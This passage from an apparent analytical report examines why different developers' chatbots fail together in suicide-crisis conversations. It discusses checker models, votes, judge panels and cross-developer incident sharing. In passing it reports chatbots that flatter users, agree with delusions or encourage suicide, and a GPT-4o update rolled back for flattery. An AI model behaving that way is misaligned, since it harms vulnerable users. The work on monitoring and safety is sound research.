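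Researchers could test this more directly by giving several developers' models two versions of the same system prompt. Both versions would contain the same advice on empathy and referrals, but only one would include a rule to ask directly about suicide. If leaving out the rule made the models fail to ask in the same conversations more often, this would show that a shared omission can cause co-failure. *Risk and Refusal* came close to this design by giving eight models the same clinician-written instructions, but it compared only their average results. Neither design would show how much of the overlap comes from guidelines that models learned during training. To measure that, researchers would need to tune copies of one model with different rater guidelines and test them on the same conversations.

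## Whether a second developer's model adds safety

How much a second developer's model improves safety depends on what a company or user wants it to do.

### Four uses for a second model

| Use | How it works | Joint failure that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | A second model reads each reply before the user sees it | The first model writes a bad reply and the checker approves it |
| Vote | Several models answer the same question and the majority decides | Most of the models make the same mistake |
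| Fallback | A second model takes over when the first one fails | The second model fails in the same conversation |
| Another chatbot | The user takes the problem to a competitor's product | Every chatbot the user tries fails them |

A company has to build the checker, the vote or the fallback, but users can already switch chatbots on their own.

### Checking replies before they reach the user

Suppose a chatbot fails in 200 of 1,000 crisis conversations, and another developer's model checks every reply. If the checker's errors are independent of the chatbot's and it misses 20% of the failures, 40 get through and the failure rate drops from 20% to 4%. If the two models share some weaknesses and the checker misses half of the failures, 100 get through and the rate drops only to 10%. The checker still halves the number of failures, but 60 more get through than a company that assumed independence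 would expect.

The checker's general accuracy would not reveal this problem. It might miss 20% of bad replies from a mixture of chatbots but 50% of those from this one. The two models' failure rates as chatbots would not reveal it either, because writing a good reply and spotting a bad one are different tasks.

Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest score in DistressBench, yet it is one of the three judges on the panel that Rein and colleagues chose for its agreement with clinicians. As a judge, it only had to decide whether a reply met a criterion that a clinician had already approved. When the researchers asked it which of two replies was better, it preferred a clinician's reply to a deliberately weak one in only 66% of 32 pairs. The other 21 models they tested did so at least 91% of the time.

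A checker will probably do better with specific questions, such as whether the reply asks if the user is safe, than with a general question about quality. But DistressBench has a separate list of criteria for each conversation, and a checker in a real app would need one list that works for everyone. If that list left out the same things as the rater guidelines, the checker would approve replies that left them out too.

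The direct way to measure a checker is to collect the chatbot's real replies, ask clinicians to identify the bad ones, and count how many of those the checker approves. A bad reply that the checker catches still needs to be fixed, and in DistressBench, models that recognised an omission fixed it only 53.2% of the time. At that rate, if a checker caught 160 of the 200 bad replies, about 85 would be fixed and 115 users would still get a bad reply. The second developer's model could write the replacement instead, but then its own failures in writing replies would matter too.

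### When separate teams wrote the same program

Software engineers tried something similar decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification. A computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. If the versions failed independently, two of them would rarely fail on the same input, so the vote would correct nearly all mistakes.

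In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

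Some students made the same mistakes even though they had never worked together. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This oversight caused one program to fail on 231 inputs and another to fail on 37 of the same inputs. The second program could have corrected the first on the other 194, but the first could not have corrected any of the second's failures.

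Knight and Leveson said the specification was not to blame, because they had used a version that earlier researchers had already tested. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, much as some crisis conversations are harder for every chatbot. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

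Some systems used a second program only to detect when the two programs' outputs differed. The Airbus A310 had two programs for controlling the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected and backup procedures kept the flight safe. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a difference turned the signals red. These systems work because they have a safe fallback. A chatbot has no equally safe fallback, since a user in crisis may experience silence or a stock refusal as rejection. Handing the conversation to a trained person would come closest, but most chatbots cannot do that.

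Testing also becomes impractical for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when software must be extremely reliable. Suppose two chatbots each give a dangerous reply in one in 1,000 crisis conversations. If their failures were independent, both would fail in one in a million. To be 95% confident that the joint rate was that low, researchers would need about three million test conversations without a joint failure.

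### Votes among language models

Language models make it cheap to produce many versions of a program. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked twelve models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest. To judge the votes, they calculated:

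share of possible gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

| Programs in the vote | Average reliability | Share of possible gain, all votes | Share when one model wrote every program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.90 | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 44% | 24% |

Voting achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if failures had been independent, but mixing models helped. In votes of three, each of the twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than from further attempts of its own. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible improvement in votes of three and 69% in votes of five. Changing the prompt style made little difference, so asking one model the same question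 in several ways is probably a poor substitute for asking a different model.

No combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98, and the most reliable pair, which included it, reached 0.97. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. If that holds for crisis conversations, using different models would help least with the unusual cases where a single model most needs a backup.

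Tests on medical questions gave a similar result. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and formed four groups of three models that voted. The groups were more accurate than the average of all 34 models, but on average they did not beat their best member. All three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. If three models each got 20% of questions wrong independently, all three would be wrong on 0.8% of questions, and they would not always choose the same wrong answer.

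Models still gave identical wrong answers when they received reference text from a radiology website, at an average rate of 6.5%. In a group with models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, the text raised the accuracy of the vote from 85.5% to 87.0% but also raised the rate of identical wrong answers from 7.0% to 9.0%. That increase is only four questions and could be chance, but the shared text may have misled the models in the same way.

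When Wind and colleagues instead provided a clinician's explanation of the correct answer, with one distracting sentence added, that group's rate fell to 2.0%. Chatbots can't count on having such an explanation, but the result suggests that good shared information can prevent some failures that a vote would not. An accurate directory of local helplines might help a user in Dublin more than two extra models that also recommend American numbers.

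Chatbots can't easily vote on free-text replies, but they can vote on whether a message suggests a crisis. The choice of rule then matters a great deal. Suppose three developers' detectors each miss 20% of crises and wrongly flag 5% of ordinary conversations, and all their errors are independent:

| When the system raises an alarm | Crises missed | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector, used alone, flags it | 20% | 5% |
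| Any of the three flags it | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| At least two flag it | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three flag it | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Under majority rule, two detectors that miss a hint can overrule the only one that noticed it. If any detector can raise the alarm, the system misses the hint only when all three do, but it raises far more false alarms. If the three detectors always made the same mistakes, every rule would miss 20% of crises and flag 5% of ordinary conversations, so the company would gain nothing by paying for two extra detectors.

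### Panels of judge models

Researchers already rely on diversity when they use several models to grade replies. They can estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides from the average correlation between its judges' errors, ρ:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6 (1/0.391).

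When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people chose it, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings. But differences in how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

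The benefit of using judges from different developers is less clear. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two replies was better. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among the leading models, errors correlated about as strongly between developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

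*SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping, found a bigger difference. Errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Some judges in the same family seem to have differed only in their prompts, which may have widened the gap. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. Partly independent judges can therefore still be useful, even though Kohli's panel did no better than its best member.

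A weaker model can add more to a panel than another strong one. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of three leading models from different developers was still more accurate, at 93.3%. But on a second dataset, about the safety of replies, the mixed panel was the most accurate panel tested.

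### What DistressBench's panel can and cannot show

To choose the judges for DistressBench, Rein and colleagues ranked all 455 possible panels of three from 15 candidate models by how well they matched the three clinicians' grades for 75 of the conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The winning panel, made up of Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.732, while the clinicians' agreement with one another scored 0.640. A majority of three smooths out individual quirks, so the higher score doesn't make the panel more expert than a clinician.

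Choosing the best of 455 panels could have inflated its score, but the score fell only to 0.726 when the researchers repeated the selection and tested it on conversations they had left out. Many other panels were almost as good, and the top panel's lead over the second-best was too small to be meaningful.

The researchers also had three different judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Large and GPT-5.6 Luna, regrade one reply from each model to every conversation. This panel had ranked only 308th of 455, with a kappa of 0.718. It put the 25 chatbots in almost the same order as before, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.996, where 1 means an identical order. But it was stricter, scoring them 4.5 percentage points lower on average.

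The near-identical order shows that the ranking hardly depends on which of these panels did the grading, but not that either panel is right. The panels could agree because both graded correctly or because both missed the same thing, and each included a judge from Google. Clinicians' verdicts are better evidence because clinicians learned to recognise distress in a different way. If all the judges overlook a remark about being a burden and the clinicians don't, comparing their verdicts will reveal the error.

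Even that comparison is weaker for some failures than for others. The panel's kappa with clinicians was 0.845 for crisis resources but only 0.488 for recognising distress, where the clinicians agreed least. Models could also most easily share a blind spot in recognising distress. A company that wants to use a panel as a live safeguard should therefore test it separately on missed hints, with more clinicians and clearer criteria.

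Explicit criteria may also reduce the favouritism that Goel and colleagues found in judge models. Rein and colleagues removed the judge made by the same developer as the chatbot being judged, and found no sign that this judge had favoured the chatbot.

### Taking over when the first model fails

A fallback is easiest to build for obvious failures, such as Claude Fable 5's blank replies in DistressBench, because software can detect an empty message immediately. The blanks arrived after a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 16.8 for the model's real replies. Switching to one of the other Anthropic models, which nearly always replied, would therefore have added little delay.

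It is much harder to know when to switch models if the first one writes a fluent reply that misses the point. Low confidence is an unreliable signal for switching. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Without reference text, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. If a company switched only when confidence fell below a threshold low enough to keep most correct answers, it would also keep many of the dangerous ones.

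Users who switch chatbots face the same problem, because they have to realise that the first reply was bad. They will probably notice a cold refusal, but a user whose chatbot agrees with their delusion has little reason to look for a second opinion.

People who switch to another developer's chatbot may get less protection than they expect if both chatbots learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this mathematically for models that make yes-or-no decisions. It distinguishes two reasons why several providers' models might all be wrong about the same person. One is random choices during each model's training, and training more models on the same data can help with that. The other is that the shared data contain nobody like that person, and more training runs can't supply the missing information.

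Suppose that one in 1,000 people expresses distress in a particular way. A random sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of including none of them. If ten companies train on the same sample and it misses this group, all ten models have the same gap. If two companies each collect their own sample of 1,000, the chance that both samples miss the group falls to about 14%. A single sample of 3,000 would have a 5% chance of missing it. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, making a joint failure much rarer requires more independent data, no matter how many models there are.

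Chatbots learn from far more text than this, probably including some from such a group. The argument applies better to the much smaller sets of example replies that clinicians write for later training, which could easily leave out a particular kind of distress. Two developers might therefore protect users better if they recruited different clinicians and different people with experience of suicidal thoughts than if they bought the same examples.

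### False alarms, delay and privacy

Even an accurate checker can raise many false alarms because crises are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations involves a crisis, and the chatbot fails in 20% of those. A million conversations would contain 200 bad crisis replies. A checker that caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations would raise 160 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm replaced the reply with a standard crisis message, many people who had asked about something else would receive a helpline number, and some users in crisis would receive the standard message instead of a good reply.

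A company could avoid most of these false alarms by checking only conversations that a detector has already flagged. But this would leave out conversations with hints that the detector missed, where a second opinion could be most valuable. Checking flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest would cost less than checking every conversation, and the company could at least estimate how much its detector misses.

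Checking also takes time. Chatbots usually show a reply as they write it, but a checker has to read the whole reply before judging it. If the company shows the reply immediately, the checker can only correct a bad reply after the user has read it. Answering a short list of yes-or-no questions should take a checker less time than writing a second reply. If several models run at the same time and vote, the company still has to wait for enough of them to finish.

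Using a competitor's model can also mean sending that company some of the most private things a user has ever written. A company can avoid this by running an open model on its own servers. If the low correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between small open models and leading ones also holds for crisis replies, such a model might be a better checker than you would expect from its chatbot scores. The company could test this by running the model on conversations from users who have consented, without changing any replies. Clinicians would need to read some of the replies it approved as well as those it flagged, because otherwise nobody would see the failures that both models missed.

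## Sharing incidents between developers

When a developer finds a crisis conversation that its chatbot handled badly, it can fix its own model. Its competitors also need to hear about the conversation if their models would often fail in it too.

Suppose seven developers' models each fail in 20% of crisis conversations, and one developer discovers a failure. If the models fail independently, an average of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 of the other six would also fail in that conversation. If each of the other models fails in half of the conversations in which the first one failed, the average is 6 × 0.5 = 3.

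As with backup models, the raw overlap matters here, whatever its cause. In the earlier example with 200 hard and 800 easy conversations, a conversation that one model has failed has a 60% chance of being hard. Each other model then has a 40% chance of failing it too, so difficulty alone would bring the average to 2.4.

Overlap between models' failures matters most when the failures are rare and serious. If each model gives a dangerous reply in 1% of conversations and the models fail independently, a warning from one developer would be relevant to at least one of the six competitors in only about 1 in 17 incidents. If each competitor's model instead fails in 20% of the conversations in which the first model failed, each incident would recur in an average of 1.2 competitors' models. Nobody appears to have published this conditional rate for crisis conversations, so we don't know how useful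 a warning would be.

### What developers already exchange

The main formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Would a failure in a crisis conversation fit? |
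|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (ways to make a model break its rules), adversarial inputs, poisoned training data | Possibly, if the user got past the model's safeguards |
| Threats | People who try to access or manipulate models without permission, and their methods | Hardly ever |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and model autonomy | No |

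An ordinary missed hint, such as a chatbot ignoring a user's remark about being a burden, almost certainly falls outside the agreement. The first category includes flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which could be read to cover this failure, since no developer intends it. But the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, calls the scope "deliberately narrow" and limits it to the most serious and distinctive risks of advanced AI. It never mentions suicide, self-harm or mental health. A jailbreak that a suicidal user discovered might fall inside the agreement, because the same trick could also unlock other dangerous information.

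The Forum keeps the scope narrow to connect the teams that work on a particular problem, and it warns that a vague mandate produces a large number of reports that nobody can use. Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists would have little use for a report about a model missing a hint that a user was in crisis. A separate channel for crisis conversations that includes clinicians might work better than widening this one.

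Such a channel could still copy much of the Forum's design. Members may use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, including testing models and generating training data to close known safety gaps. The brief also distinguishes voluntary sharing from formal incident reports to governments, and recommends voluntary sharing for near-misses. A missed hint with no known consequence is a near-miss.

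Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that, under the agreement, members have already shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and have developed test datasets for biological and cyber risks. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership. Wider sharing would matter a lot for crisis conversations, because xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral are not members and their models have appeared in the same tests as members' models.

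Developers mostly work alone on mental health, which Saltz and Leibowicz blame on legal sensitivities and competition. In *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health*, published just before their March workshop, Leibowicz and Saltz (2026) argue that this isolation harms users because some companies haven't adopted solutions that others have already found. They add that many companies consult the same small pool of clinicians and people with lived experience, who answer the same questions repeatedly. The article gives no example of a solution that one company had and another lacked, but the large differences between models in DistressBench and Transluce's evaluation suggest that some exist.

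More than 50people attended the workshop, including staff from several developers. Participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to a person or organisation without consent. They wanted a neutral third party to hold sensitive conversation data for researchers. Saltz and Leibowicz concluded afterwards that trusted venues for sharing information did not yet exist.

Transluce's evaluation is the closest thing to a working example. According to Axios' *Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), the developers scanned a week of their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, not the conversations. Transluce has released MHUsage, a dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed legal agreements for the evaluation. Transluce published a template of these agreements and, following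 a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, disclosed the conditions that could affect its independence and access.

In MHUsage, developers give information to an outside evaluator, and competitors see only what the evaluator publishes. The patterns describe how people use the chatbots rather than particular failures, so a developer could contribute without disclosing its worst incident of the year.

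### What the law makes developers report

Some developers must report serious incidents to governments. Developers of general-purpose models can use the European Union's Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. According to a late-2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, companies that sign the code's safety chapter must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in media reports and research papers, and give users and outside developers a clear way to report them.

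The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a person's death or serious harm to their health. A suicide could therefore qualify if a model contributed to it, though that contribution is hard to establish. A near-miss would not qualify, even if it exposed the same weakness.

Chinese rules from 2023 require providers to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report to the authorities. These rules are poorly suited to most failures in crisis conversations, because a cold refusal or a missed hint isn't unlawful content. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies with companion chatbots to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must describe the company's protocols and give the number of crisis referrals, but that number won't include crises the company missed.

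None of these duties is designed to warn other developers. A company reports to an authority, and other developers learn about the incident only if the authority passes the information on.

The American Medical Association wants Congress to require safety monitoring of chatbots after release and reporting of serious incidents, according to Medical Economics. An unsourced online summary also describes a 2026 call by clinicians for AI companies to share their safety data, but it names no signatories, and the call itself doesn't seem to be public. Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* describes a workshop where researchers, companies and officials recommended clearer categories of harm and more coordination. Shared categories would be useful because two companies can't compare incidents if one files a missed hint of suicide risk under "suicide" and the other under "unhelpful reply".

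### How an exchange could work

The procedure below is one possible design, and its example and numbers are invented.

A clinician at company A reads a random sample of crisis conversations from users who have consented to this. In one, the chatbot provides a household budget but ignores the user's remark about being a burden. A second clinician agrees that the reply missed a warning sign. The company then reruns the conversation 20 times to check whether the failure recurs, and the model fails in 12 of the runs.

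A random sample can include hints that the detector missed, and users and relatives can also reveal failures. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a mother shared nearly 1,800 pages of her daughter's conversations with ChatGPT. The family had learned about the conversations only months after the daughter's death. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, collects chat logs from people who have experienced AI-related psychosis. Tech Policy Press reported that Jared Moore's team used this collection as one source for a study of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people.

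Next, company A removes the personal details. A rare job, a small town and a recent divorce may together identify someone even after the name is deleted. So instead of editing the transcript, a clinician describes the pattern without quoting the user: the person hints at being a burden, then immediately asks for practical help, and never mentions death.

Clinicians use this description to write ten new conversations with invented people. One might be a retired teacher who wants to reorganise her bills, and another might be a student who asks for a revision timetable. Company A first tests its own model on these conversations. If the model failed 60% of the time in the original conversation but fails only 5% of the time in the new ones, the description probably leaves out whatever caused the failure.

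Each conversation also needs a harmless version in which the user wants the same budget but hasn't made the worrying remark. Otherwise, a model could pass by asking everyone who wants a budget whether they are suicidal.

A neutral organisation then tests the other developers' models. Running each of the ten conversations 20 times on seven models produces 1,400 replies, and the twins produce another 1,400. The repetitions are worthwhile because a model that fails 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of passing five runs in a row, but only a 1% chance of passing 20. Judge models could grade most of the replies, as long as clinicians also check a sample of those that passed. For a long conversation, the testers would need a simulated user.

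The testers need permission from each company. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* argues that leading companies' terms of service prohibit much outside safety research, so a tester could face a ban or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in 2024 asking for protection. Agreements like those Transluce signed could remove this risk for one organisation and let it test the apps as well as the APIs.

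The organisation tells each developer how its model did. It gives them five of the ten conversations to work with and keeps the other five for a second test after the repair. The results might look like this:

| Developer | Failures before repair | After repair, conversations it received | After repair, held-back conversations | Harmless twins treated as a crisis after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
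| A | 60% | 2% | 41% | 3% |
| B | 45% | 6% | 9% | 4% |
| C | 50% | 1% | 3% | 38% |
| D | 4% | No repair needed | – | – |

Company A's model has mostly learned the five examples and still misses the same kind of hint elsewhere. Company B has fixed the weakness. Company C's model now catches the hint but treats more than a third of ordinary budget requests as a crisis. Company D's model rarely failed, so D may have a solution it could explain to the others.

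If companies did this for many incidents, they would learn how often a second developer's model fails when the first one has failed. The example of seven developers is missing this number. The exchange couldn't show how often the models fail overall, because every case in it starts with a failure. It would also contain more failures from the companies that looked hardest for them.

The full procedure could take weeks, so if a model is encouraging suicide, its developer should send a short warning first and rebuild the pattern later. It may also need to withdraw the model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI published an account of that incident, so its competitors could check their own models for the same problem without any formal exchange.

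### Privacy, lawsuits, competition law and bad publicity

People who write to a chatbot about suicide have not agreed to have their conversations shared with its developer's competitors. Removing names may not protect them enough, which is why Stamatis and colleagues did not release their de-identified transcripts to the public. Exchanging rebuilt patterns instead avoids most of the problem, because the transcript never leaves the company that already has it.

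Researchers can also get answers from private conversations without reading them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's users. Anthropic ran the studies and gave the groups aggregate results to analyse. Before using any Claude data, Anthropic tried each study on a public collection of chats, which let the researchers correct their questions, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version. A similar tool could count how often a pattern occurs at each company, but it would be less suited to discovering an unfamiliar failure, because someone has to know what to look for.

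Lawsuits are a harder problem. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and other companies over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. If a developer shares a report of a weakness, the report could become evidence that the developer knew about it. Receiving a report is also risky, because a developer that ignored the warning would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. For this reason, a developer's lawyers might prefer that it never receive such reports.

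Staying out of an exchange protects a company less than it seems to, because published tests already name models and describe their weaknesses. But companies probably won't share their worst incidents without some legal protection. Lawmakers could stop courts from using a report to the exchange as evidence while leaving the original conversation and the company's internal records available to the family. If the protection covered those records too, companies could use the exchange to hide evidence.

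Competition law limits what rival developers may agree on. The Frontier Model Forum says that its legal arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules, so the obstacle is manageable, at least for security information. The legal risk would grow if developers used incident sharing to agree on which features to release or to set standards that small competitors couldn't afford to meet. It would be safer to exchange only patterns and test results, let each company choose its own fix, and admit companies that aren't members of the Forum.

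If newspapers judge developers by how many incidents they report, the developer that searches most carefully will look the most dangerous. The exchange could avoid this by keeping the source of each report confidential and publishing every model's result on the same test. Permanent secrecy would reduce the pressure on developers to fix failures, so the exchange could set a deadline after which it names the models that still fail. Software security researchers often give companies a similar deadline. Conversations that draw out dangerous information should stay private even after the deadline, because publishing them would show other people how to get it.

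### A comparison with aviation

The Frontier Model Forum's brief names aviation as an industry that AI developers could learn from. In the US, NASA has run the well-known Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near-misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

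The scheme separates the organisation that collects reports from the one that punishes violations. Similarly, an exchange for crisis conversations could be run by a body that neither regulates nor sells chatbots. The scheme also accepts reports of events in which nobody was hurt, and in an exchange for crisis conversations, such reports would provide most of the useful warnings about missed hints.

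A pilot, though, usually knows that something went wrong, whereas a user whose chatbot missed a hint may not. Someone at the company has to find the failure. The FAA's waiver protects individuals from a regulator's penalty, so it would do little to reassure a company that fears a lawsuit from a grieving family.

In an exchange for chatbot incidents, a developer that receives a rebuilt conversation could run it on its own model and find out the same day whether the model makes the same mistake. This would be a major advantage over aviation, where an airline that reads about another crew's near-miss has to guess how its own crews would have acted.

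### When every developer makes the same repair

Sharing can also make later failures more alike. If company A also sends the other six the training examples it used for its repair, any kind of distress missing from those examples will be missing from all seven repairs. Leibowicz and Saltz present "more standardized experiences of 'safety'" across products as a benefit of collaboration, and for many users it would still be one.

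The table compares a shared repair with separate repairs after an incident. Both start from the earlier example, in which each model fails in 200 of 1,000 conversations and any second model also fails in half of those. The shared repair is assumed to prevent more failures in each model but leave nearly the same failures in all of them, while separate repairs are assumed to prevent fewer failures but leave the overlap at half.

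| Out of 1,000 conversations | Before repair | One shared repair | Separate repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given chatbot fails | 200 | 100 | 120 |
| That chatbot and a given second one both fail | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Average number of the six other developers that share each failure | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |

A shared repair, like a common referral rule, is better for someone who uses only one chatbot but barely helps someone who would try a second. No study appears to have measured how much a shared repair increases the overlap between models' failures in crisis conversations, so the size of the increase is a guess. If nearly all users rely on one chatbot, the shared repair may be the right choice even if the increase is large.

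A shared detector would create another problem, because developers also use detectors to discover failures. Suppose all seven companies bought the same one and it missed a certain kind of hint. None of them would flag those conversations or have an incident to report. They would find the missed conversations only through random samples and complaints from users or relatives.

Shared test sets have a similar weakness, because if every developer tunes its model to the same test, the models may all improve on what it covers but remain weak in the same other areas. Shared tests do make models much easier to compare. Participants in the Partnership on AI workshop made a cross-industry benchmark an early priority, since each company currently measures itself by its own rubric. OpenAI has released MentalHealthBench openly, and Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026.

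Keeping test questions hidden prevents a developer from training on the exact questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, built its AILuminate benchmark with reserve prompts so that it can replace those in use, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers as saying that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But hiding the questions doesn't help if the criteria omit something. New questions written by the same clinicians would probably have the same gap, so a benchmark should also change some of its question writers from time to time.

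How much to share should depend on the kind of failure. Developers should send a corrected helpline number to every company immediately, because all their models should give the same number. They should also share repairs that stop models from giving dangerous information, since most users won't get a second opinion before acting on it. For failures of judgement, such as when to ask about suicide or how to respond to a story that may be about the user, developers could share the pattern and the test results but write their own training examples with different clinicians. A small developer without clinicians might need to borrow a competitor's examples at first and replace them later. After each round of repairs, the neutral organisation could test all the models on new conversations to see whether their remaining failures overlap more than before.
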